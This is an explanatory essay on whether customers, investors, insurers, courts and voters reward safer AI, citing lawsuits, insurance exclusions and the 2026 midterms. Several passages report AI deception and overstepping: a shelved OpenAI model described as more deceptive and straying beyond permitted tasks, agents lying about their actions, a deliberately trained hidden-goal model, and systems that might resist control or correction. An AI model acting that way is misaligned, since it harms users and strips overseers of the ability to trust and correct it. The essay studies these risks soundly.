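Anthropic has sold well to businesses. Nolan cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which Anthropic had about a third of the business market, compared with 25 per cent for OpenAI and about 20 per cent for Google. Menlo Ventures owns part of Anthropic, but the larger problem with treating these sales as evidence of demand for safety is that Claude is also very good at writing software. In the survey by Zou, people used Claude as their main assistant for 33 per cent of coding tasks, nearly five times its share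 overall. If its guardrails were the main attraction, one would expect it to do just as well with people who want medical or personal advice.

Developers who can switch models by changing a line of code seem to care mostly about price and performance. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. In February 2026, the most popular model on OpenRouter came from MiniMax, a Chinese company with low prices, and the highest-ranked Claude model was fifth. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of large businesses, which often sign contracts with a single supplier and ask detailed questions about security.

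Businesses pay for some kinds of safety. A bank, for example, won't use a chatbot that leaks account details. But it gains much less if the supplier also stops the model from helping a stranger design a biological virus, and it may be annoyed if the filters sometimes block its own staff.

The Pentagon, a rich and sophisticated customer, wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic would accept, and it punished the company for holding to them. Private users then rewarded Anthropic for refusing, but the government could also threaten its other business, because firms that work for the military might have to stop using a supplier labeled a supply-chain risk. A large buyer can use its market power to weaken safeguards as well as to demand them.

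### The safety research that pays

The topics companies choose to study give some idea of which dangers they have a commercial reason to reduce. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and considered whether research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The table lists the larger topics and some of the most neglected ones.

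| Topic | Share of papers | Commercial reason to study it |
|---|---|---|
| Training models with human feedback | 39% | Strong, because it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 24% | Indirect, through better understanding of models and easier hiring |
| Robustness, or behaving well in unfamiliar situations | 13% | Strong, because customers can then use AI for more important work |
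| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 11% | Fairly strong, but companies gain from tests that are easy to pass |
| Power-seeking, or acquiring money and influence in pursuit of a goal | 4% | Weak, because restraint could make AI agents less useful |
| Building deceptive models on purpose in order to study them | 1% | Weak |
| Dangers from many AI systems interacting | None | Weak |

The four largest topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. Human feedback is the clearest example of safety research that is profitable. Researchers developed it to make AI do what people want, and it turned raw language models into assistants that people would buy. Power-seeking is nearly the opposite case. A system that manages a supply chain is more valuable if it plans far ahead and pursues its goal persistently, but those tendencies make researchers worry that it might resist control.

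Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. Companies may keep some safety work secret, especially if publishing it would help attackers, and a paper can take a week or a year. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of the people who run the companies. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers even though its competitors had similar customers, which suggests that its founders' interests mattered at least as much as the market.

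Their pessimism about companies building deceptive models for study now looks overdone. They expected companies to gain little further incentive to do this, but in March 2025 Anthropic described training a model with a hidden goal and challenging four teams of researchers to discover it, which three did. Hardly any customers would have asked for that experiment, though it may help the company recruit researchers or persuade regulators that it is responsible. If such work depends on a few people's convictions, it could stop when those people leave or money runs short.

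### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a market that rewards careful companies, and the recent history of the industry mostly supports them.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise did not properly tell regulators about the dragging. California suspended its permits 22 days after the crash, and two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the time and money the business still needed in an increasingly competitive market.

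A state agency took away Cruise's permission to operate, and its owner later gave up on it. Passengers had little to do with the collapse, because the service stopped before they could boycott it. Cruise was punished at least as much for hiding the facts as for the crash, which gave other companies a strong reason to report accidents honestly.

Waymo, its main competitor, had expanded more cautiously and took over much of the market. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, they had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis. Passengers have been willing to pay extra for them. In spring 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber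 and $14.44 for Lyft. The theory of buyer pressure predicts such a premium, but passengers may have been paying for privacy, a smooth ride or the novelty of a driverless car.

Waymo's cars had a good average record, but they failed in an unusual way in November 2026. Several drove into a closed construction area on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one still had no fix.

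Regulators responded quickly to this warning shot. They didn't have to wait for a death, prove that Waymo was to blame or ask passengers to give up anything. They could act because cars drive on public roads in front of witnesses, companies must report crashes, and the state can restrict a permit without shutting down the whole business. Waymo kept driving in cities in the meantime.

Researchers can't count most other AI harm per mile in this way, and even Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to learn much about a fault that appears once in ten billion miles.

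### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. By the earlier test for link 4, this is important evidence if OpenAI would have released the model without outside pressure.

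Customers could well be the explanation. Businesses increasingly let AI agents change their code, read their email and spend their money, and an agent that exceeds its permissions or lies about what it did would soon harm them. OpenAI also lost less by waiting than "shelved" suggests. It was still selling GPT-6 Astra, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Competition from Anthropic and Google made any delay unwelcome, but those companies would also have gladly taken OpenAI's customers if its model had misbehaved.

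OpenAI attributed the decision to its own standards rather than an order from a regulator. Regulation could still have had some influence, because a company that ignores its own safety tests and then has an accident gives legislators a strong argument for stricter rules. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The company did not say who first asked for those requirements, which makes it harder to judge how far officials were responsible.

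Conscience is also a reasonable explanation. About three weeks before the news, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote candidly about the unsolved problem of alignment in a message that Marcus called "distressing". Such fears give a company's leaders a personal reason to hold back a model that behaves worse than the last one. But it is hard to prove that conscience was decisive when caution was also good for business.

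The answer is probably a mixture of the three, and customers alone were probably reason enough. A more revealing case would be a model that pleased every customer and failed only a test for hidden deception, while a competitor was about to release something better. Shelving a model also stops only its sale, so OpenAI could still have used GPT-6.1 Astra for its own research.

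## Do investors, insurers and courts make unsafe AI expensive?

A company whose customers stay loyal can still pay for careless AI through a lower share price, more expensive insurance or damages in court. By late 2026, the clearest changes to products had come after lawsuits. Investors had shown little sign of penalising dangerous AI, and many insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their standard policies.

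### Share prices after AI failures

Researchers have run only a few event studies of AI failures, and the results differ widely. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies' market value fell, and small companies lost more than large ones. Inaccurate systems did the most damage to share prices, followed by unsafe, intrusive and unfair ones. This order fits the theory of buyer pressure, because an inaccurate service annoys the people who pay for it, while an unfair one often hurts somebody else.

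*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found the largest effect, an average abnormal loss of 21 per cent. But it covered only five American firms, so unrelated trouble at one or two of them could explain much of the average. Airlines lost about 1.3 per cent after a fatal crash, and investors are unlikely to react 16 times as strongly to a faulty algorithm.

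*Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) tracked companies' share prices from five trading days before to five days after each of 31 large fines imposed under European data-protection law between 2020 and 2022. Only three companies had a statistically significant fall, of between 9 and 13 per cent, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 31 tests. The largest fall, Amazon's, is doubtful because the study dates the company's €746 million fine to February 2022, but Amazon had disclosed it the previous July. Many of the fines also had little to do with AI, such as the one British Airways received after hackers stole customers' data.

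None of this work measures what investors thought of OpenAI or Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares in those years. Alphabet and Microsoft were publicly traded, but they earn money from so many products that one bad chatbot answer hardly affects their value.

Investors respond more clearly to progress. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared the shares that usually moved most with AI against those that moved least. In the five days after a release by a leading developer, the first group outperformed the second by 1.7 per cent, or 0.9 per cent after adjusting for other known influences on returns. Most of these shares were not the developers' own, so the figures don't measure what a developer would lose by delaying a release for more tests, but they suggest that shareholders in general welcome faster AI progress.

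*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by the kind of AI risk they described and tested whether companies more exposed to each kind earned different returns. The results varied by kind of risk. One important group of articles covered information, governance and regulation, and more of this news tended to mean clearer policy. Investors may therefore care more about how government policy will affect AI companies than about whether AI will harm the public.

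### What companies tell their investors

US-listed companies must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as such a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether these warnings matched the harm that followed. They used language models to classify 1,901 AI incidents and the companies' filings before and after each one. A human checker mostly agreed with the classifications.

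In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or afterwards. Companies disclosed the risk type in their filings for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news or to democracy. Alphabet, for example, had warned investors about harmful chatbot output before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But it did not disclose the type of harm that occurred when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

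Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to the legal test, which counts harm to outsiders only if it is likely to cost the company money. As evidence that disclosure can work when the law requires the right facts, they cite a fall in injuries at American mines after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, which is how markets should work. But a company could also exploit this weaker reaction by listing every imaginable risk in vague terms.

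### Interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for investors' beliefs about AI in interest rates instead of share prices. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many investors believed either, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would rise. A simple version of the standard model is

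$$r \approx \rho + \gamma g + p.$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person and *p* is the yearly chance of extinction. *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 0.5 per cent, growth of 1.5 per cent, *γ* equal to 1 and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2 per cent. If people expected growth of 10 per cent instead, the rate would be 10.5 per cent. If they expected growth of 1.5 per cent but a 5 per cent chance of extinction every year, the rate would be 7 per cent.

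At the end of 2025, ten-year US government bonds paid roughly 2 per cent more than inflation. By this argument, investors as a group did not expect AI to transform growth or end humanity within the decade.

The method can detect strong beliefs but not moderate fears. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years would add only about 1 percentage point to the ten-year rate, and the same chance spread over 30 years would add about a third of a point to the 30-year rate. Real rates rose by around 3 points between 2021 and 2023 as central banks fought inflation, so either increase could easily go unnoticed. Uncertainty can also hide the effect, because people who don't know what is coming may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates.

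*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tried to isolate AI's influence by studying bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The fall was unlikely to be due to chance when measured over the 15 trading days either side of a release, but the evidence was weaker over 30 days, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested.

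In the standard model, a fall in yields means investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome has become less likely. Either would be an odd response to impressive new AI. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless plenty) by about 0.1 percentage points. If those effects lasted, 30 releases would have lowered it by almost 3 points, so investors would have had to start with a much higher estimate than interest rates suggested.

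Other explanations are easier to believe. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author in the newsletter thetwocents, argues that falling yields need not be bad news for growth. In related work that Andrews and Farboodi cite, Kung and colleagues argue that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer to hold. The investment firm PIMCO also thinks AI may lower rates for some years, through better public finances and more precautionary saving. Yields could also fall if the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save much of their income. But in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of models that anyone could download. Bond yields do seem to respond to AI, but economists can't yet tell what investors believe about it.

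### Why nobody can collect on extinction

Suppose a fund manager becomes convinced that AI will probably kill everyone within 15 years and bets that interest rates will rise. The bet makes money only if other investors come to share that fear in time because, as Andrews and Farboodi point out, a payment that arrives after human extinction is worth nothing to anyone today. A wrong price normally attracts people who can profit by correcting it, but here their profit depends on persuading others first.

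Share prices are even less informative, because extinction destroys every investment at once. If one company's AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody, that takes 1 per cent off the expected value of its shares, but also off its rivals' shares and everyone's houses and pensions. Shareholders therefore can't protect themselves by switching to a safe company's shares. Event studies filter out movements of the whole market, so they could miss this danger even if investors understood it perfectly.

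### Votes and start-ups

Shareholders can also put pressure on a company by voting. In 2024 a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 37 per cent of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43 per cent. Both votes were high for proposals that management opposed, but the proposals mainly concerned issues such as jobs and discrimination. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares that give them a majority of votes, so other investors can't pass a proposal without their support.

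Investors may also resist a board that challenges management. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of building unsafe AI, but directors elsewhere could see how hard it would be to remove a successful chief executive for any reason.

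Some investors pay for safety directly. In 2025 Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, raised $50 million, and Irregular, which tests how well AI systems resist attack and how much they could help attackers, raised $80 million. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion that April without a product. But its investors were also betting that it would build superintelligence, so not all of the money counts as spending on safety. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a much larger round of up to $40 billion.

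### Insurers leave, and some come back

Until recently, many businesses were insured against AI mistakes under policies that didn't mention AI. Fenwick, a law firm, gives the example of a cyber policy that pays when a data breach involves an AI system. Insurers call this "silent" cover and dislike it because they never set a price for it.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies protect a business against claims that it injured members of the public or damaged their property. The definition of generative AI covers almost any system that learns from data and can produce text, images, audio, video or code (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The insurer Berkley wrote its own exclusion and labelled it "Absolute",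 according to Jones Day (2026). S&P Global reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to limit such claims.

Insurers that have permission to use an AI exclusion may not use it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) reported that filings for these exclusions were increasing, but that nobody would know how widely insurers applied them until customers renewed their policies. Jones Day thinks some cyber and property policies may still pay, for instance if an AI logistics system fails and interrupts a company's supplies.

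Insurance exclusions can make AI safer by leaving companies to pay for their own accidents. A hospital without cover for AI accidents might test its chatbot more carefully, or refuse to buy one unless the developer promises to pay for mistakes, which could put pressure on the developer too. But a small firm with little to lose may carry on without insurance, and its victims may get nothing.

Other insurers see a business opportunity. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95 to 85 per cent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with its own safety standard and has auditors test AI agents for problems such as invented answers and data leaks. S&P Global reports that another start-up,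 Testudo, plans to enter the market as larger insurers pull back.

An insurer that pays for accidents has reason to find out what causes them. American car insurers paid for crash tests, and after a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, cyber insurers began to refuse customers who didn't require a second proof of identity at login. But AI insurers have far fewer claims to learn from than those insurers had. If they can't tell careful customers from careless ones, they will charge both about the same, and being insured will give the careless ones less reason to improve.

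Insurers therefore act as private regulators mainly for failures that are frequent and small enough to measure. They have little influence over the biggest developers. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source put the amount much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves.

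### Losses too large to insure

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million AI accident this year. If the accidents are independent, about 100 businesses will claim and the total will almost certainly be between $70 million and $130 million. The insurer can charge each customer a little over $10,000 and keep a modest reserve.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the accidents happen only if that model fails everywhere at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but nobody claims in a typical year, and about once in a hundred years every business claims at once and the insurer needs $10 billion immediately. Keeping that much capital ready is expensive, so the insurer has to charge far more than the average loss, and many customers won't pay it. This is a realistic possibility because thousands of companies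 already build on the same few models.

Insurance would not work for a large enough disaster, whatever the premium. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025, so they could not pay for a $5 trillion catastrophe. An insurer can lose only its own capital, so it also has little reason to care whether a disaster costs two or a hundred times that amount. It could offer cover against human extinction for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay a claim.

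### The chatbot lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company's Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Had the judge accepted that defence, it could have stopped many similar cases before trial.

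Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide. They also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) called the agreement a landmark. But the companies did not immediately reveal the terms, and a settlement creates no precedent, so other developers learned little about what a similar case might cost them.

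In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They argued that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The day they sued, OpenAI outlined plans to improve its safeguards and make emergency services easier to reach, and a month later it introduced parental controls. In November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

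The timing suggests that the families' lawsuits mattered, but regulators and senators were also applying pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and the day before Character.AI announced its restriction, senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. Officials and journalists had learned much of what they knew from the families' court papers, as one would expect from Goldberg and Zipursky's account of liability.

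More suits followed, and California put a group of them before one judge in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a court motion that discussed eight of them. Five of those eight were about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

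*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints filed against OpenAI in two days in October 2026. Five were private, including one that Tech Justice Law (2026) helped bring over the death of a 15-year-old. The attorneys general of eight states filed the others, and Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely promising safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. They also mention AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That claim is closer than the suicide cases to the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

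Courts will also have to decide what developers owe to people who never used their product. Fortune (2025) reported a suit by the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, which claims that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions about her. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the son's estate has sued too, and that a federal judge let that case proceed because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve it. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If many judges accept that argument, liability will protect bystanders much less.

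Sometimes the user pays for an AI tool's mistakes instead of the developer. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes a California case in which lawyers filed briefs containing precedents that an AI tool had invented. Their two firms had to pay the other side $31,000. This gives lawyers a good reason to check their work, but it affects the tool's maker only if lawyers buy a better tool instead.

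Lawsuits can cost developers a great deal when the victims are numerous and easy to identify. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors could show which books Anthropic had copied, and copyright law let them claim a fixed range of damages for each. A family suing over a death has to prove that a chatbot caused it, which is much harder.

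### A company can go bankrupt only once

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a new system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. For $1 billion, the developer could limit the damage to $500 billion without changing the chance of an accident. This would reduce the public's expected losses by $49.5 billion, but the developer would gain nothing because an accident of either size would bankrupt it.

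As a remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages to a victim's compensation when a smaller accident could have been much worse. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an uninsurable loss of $1 trillion, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a smaller accident from the same kind of fault. The expected catastrophic loss is $1 million. Adding $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident creates the same expected cost, but the company faces it before a catastrophe, while it can still pay.

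American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation. Legislators or judges would have to relax these limits. Weil also favours strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance for developers of the most dangerous systems. Insurers, with their own money at stake, would then have a say in whether a project goes ahead. But if no insurer would sell the cover, the rule would amount to a ban, and politicians might come under pressure to lower the required amount.

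American nuclear law offers a compromise. Since 1957, it has required reactor owners to buy private insurance and has capped their total liability. Since 1975, it has also required every owner to contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers. This gives each company a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, and AI developers have little such reason. The researcher Cristian Trout has suggested that the government could insure AI catastrophes and charge developers according to the risk they create. The fees would discourage dangerous projects before anything went wrong, but officials would have to estimate risks that private insurers have declined to price.

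Weil's proposal relies less on making such estimates in advance, because a court acts only after an accident has revealed a fault. It therefore depends on dangerous systems causing smaller accidents first. If a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, nobody would have a reason to sue before it was too late.

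## Do worried voters get safer AI?

Legislators, unlike courts, can set rules for a dangerous system before it hurts anyone. Americans had their best chance yet to demand such rules in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats took both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. On the same day, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

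The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so nobody can judge its work yet. But Americans have worried about AI since at least 2023, so politicians have had three years to respond.

### Did AI decide any votes?

In the NBC poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Voters could give these ratings to as many issues as they liked. Lundry (2026) notes in *Data Center Doldrums* that government corruption scored 90 per cent on this measure, the cost of living 89 per cent and the war in Iran 74 per cent.

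Lundry also describes an experiment by the pollster TrueDot, which OpenAI paid for. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". With the other half, it started by asking whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 per cent said yes. OpenAI's funding is a reason for caution about the poll as a whole, but it can hardly explain the 24-point gap between two halves of the same sample.

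Pollsters who made people choose a single issue got much lower figures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected two of these figures in *Was this the AI election?* for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Mills (2026) reports another, from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

| What pollsters asked | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor? (NBC) | 56% |
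| How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence you? (TrueDot) | 57% |
| The same, after first asking whether they had any influence (TrueDot) | 33% |
| What is the most important problem facing the country? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 3% said AI |
| What drove your vote? (Cygnal) | 1% said AI |
| What issue matters most to your vote, in your own words? (New York Times/Siena) | Under 0.5% said AI or data centres |

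The day after the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Lundry says the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see.

Others think AI had more influence on the midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, describes voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, agrees that they mattered. Its article *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that even 3 per cent is a large rise from 2024, when practically nobody would have named data centres as their top issue. It adds that opponents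 mainly fear higher electricity prices, so polls record some of their anger as concern about the cost of living.

Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, which fits poorly with this view. Its explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the subject no longer set the parties apart. Democrats in difficult seats may also have been more willing to try a new message.

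Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next morning had records that favoured AI. But Republicans were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were, and in a bad year for the party, nearly any trait common among Republicans would have been common among the losers.

A small number of voters can still matter in a close race. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. If 1 per cent of voters switched from Husted to Brown over AI, that would account for two of the five points. Hashim and colleagues quote Brad Carson, who leads a network of AI safety campaign groups, on the value of "intense voters, even if they're a small fraction of the electorate". For decades, small groups of voters who care intensely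 about gun control or abortion have influenced elections in this way.

In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner (2026) distinguishes AI's role in the election from the effect of the results on AI policy. Hashim makes the same distinction and expects the effect on policy to be much larger. Politicians who believe colleagues lost seats because of AI will act on that belief, even if no pollster can confirm it. Many had already begun to act before the vote. According to Hashim and colleagues, technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising spending, just behind foreign policy.

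### The campaign groups

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has large backing from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

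Leading the Future got poor results for its money. It spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Weeks earlier, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had reported that the group received no new donations in the third quarter.

But the safety groups' money didn't reliably win elections either. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry group may have gained a new opponent. In November, most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, as one would expect when their party was losing overall.

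These campaigns also make the election a poor example of self-correction, because they helped bring AI's dangers to voters' attention. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

### What the data centre votes were about

Voters approved 27 local measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The only result in the industry's favour was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review procedure for large industrial projects. Lundry counts a few more measures and finds that 46 out of 47 went against the industry, typically with about 77 per cent of the vote.

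People gave practical reasons. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity, land and noise. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills and 15 per cent chose harm from AI.

Opposition also grew the closer a data centre was to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in the state and 65 per cent in their own town. An unsafe model is just as dangerous when it runs in another state, so people who mainly feared AI itself would have less reason to care where the data centre was. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55 per cent of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on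 rules, but only 29 per cent would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home.

Local bans on data centres could still slow AI development. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, according to Hashim. Developers need that computing power to train new models as well as to serve customers, and a delay would give researchers and officials more time. But a ban treats careful and careless developers alike, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model. Developers could also build in a state or country that allows it, or cope with the shortage by giving their safety researchers less computing power.

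Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, sees the votes as about more than buildings. Data centres give people a visible way to act against companies they distrust, whereas no town can vote on how OpenAI tests its models. Some winning candidates also addressed both data centres and AI safety. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, called for a federal agency to regulate the most advanced models. Concern about electricity bills can therefore help elect somebody who wants safer AI, although a politician who only promised to stop a data centre can keep that promise without doing anything about AI safety.

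### Laws demanded and laws passed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was Barnett's main example of a government acting early. The order used a 1950 defence law to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. Less than 15 months later, President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. He could do this alone because Congress had never passed the order's requirements into law.

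California came closer to a lasting law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta, OpenAI and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it judged models by their size instead of by how people used them.

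Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who warn of dangers. It dropped the earlier bill's requirements for outside audits and a shutdown mechanism, and its highest fine is $1 million per violation. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so that fine would equal about 16 minutes of its revenue.

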